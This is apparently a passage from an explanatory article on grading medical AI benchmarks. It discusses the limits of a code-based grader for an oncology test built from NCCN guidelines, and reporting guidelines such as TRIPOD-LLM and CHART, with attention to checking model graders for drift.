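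The program's strictness also affects the main result, that for 42.1% of the questions (845) none of the nine models gave a correct answer. On 481 of these, the program graded all nine answers "partial". The two oncologists would have raised about 3% and 9% of the "partial" verdicts they checked to "correct". If such mistakes were spread at random, between 22% and 57% of the 481 questions would have had at least one correct answer. The true share is probably much lower, because most of the partial answers had very little in common with the expected ones, but the same program measured that overlap, so this is not independent evidence.

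Fixed code can assess only what its rules cover. A model may get no credit for proposing "ask a liver surgeon whether the tumours can be removed" if the guideline says "refer for evaluation of resectability", because the two phrases share hardly any words. A program that compares drug names will miss a tenfold overdose. Fixed code also can't assess whether an explanation would make sense to a frightened patient, so it can't replace a grader for HealthBench conversations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their program may mark an unexpected but correct answer as wrong.

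A language model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, still did five of the eight steps that turned the guidelines into test questions. Two other oncologists checked 80 of the questions that no model had got right. Both could trace 76 of the expected answers to the guideline, and both judged only two to be wrong. That is reassuring about the current version of the test, but when NCCN updates its guidelines, a new set of questions would again depend on a language model, possibly a different version of it.

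Fixed code is the best choice when a correct answer is a short item from a known list, such as a drug, a diagnosis or a decision to refer. Researchers can also use code to check the drug and dose in a reply and a model to grade the rest, which leaves fewer grades that could change when the test is repeated.

### What reporting guidelines require

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), which both sides of the JMIR AI exchange wanted researchers to follow, has 50 detailed requirements. Every study must give the model's name, version and last date of training. Researchers who evaluate a model must also report settings such as the seed and temperature and, for a closed model, the date they ran it. If the model's developer hasn't published a detail, researchers can say that it is unavailable.

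The requirements for graders are less explicit. When scoring involves judgment, researchers must describe the assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement with each other, but this item is worded for human assessors. Another item covers the "characteristics of any models involved in labelling". A careful researcher would apply both items to a model grader, but neither explicitly requires reporting the grader's own version and dates.

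CHART is a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it with 531 participants, including clinicians, journal editors and patients (*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). Researchers who follow it must report when and where they questioned the chatbot, define the standard for a good answer and describe how they evaluated performance. In a completed *CHART Checklist*, the item on names and version identifiers covers models "under evaluation", so a study could fully meet it without identifying which model snapshot graded the answers.

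*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a review from October 2026, calls for a generative AI extension to CONSORT-AI, the guideline for trials of AI systems. Trials now report a single version number, and the review recommends replacing it with a full description of the system under test. Most of the details would come from TRIPOD-LLM and from MI-CLAIM-GEN, another checklist, which also covers a system's supporting components.

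None of these requirements includes rechecking a grader during a study. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), then scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, came closer in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, which is a discussion paper and not an FDA rule. They argue that a model used to monitor a medical product after its release must first match human assessment and then be checked repeatedly for drift, because its errors carry over into the product's results.

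Evidence on compliance is thin and mostly discouraging. Before writing CHART, Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies from ChatGPT's first year. Fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the questions or the number of prompts, and most did not give enough information to identify the model. Those studies predate both guidelines, so they provide a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 kidney studies, found that researchers often left out details of the model and prompts and seldom shared code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found reporting inadequate in radiology.

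None of these reviews reports separately on graders, but the April review by Li and colleagues found no study that had tested its grader for drift. The hospital team could report such a test in two sentences: "GPT-4.1 (gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, temperature 0) graded all answers from 3 to 7 November 2025. Its average score on 50 fixed answers differed by 0.8 points between the first and last day, below our preset limit of 3.4."
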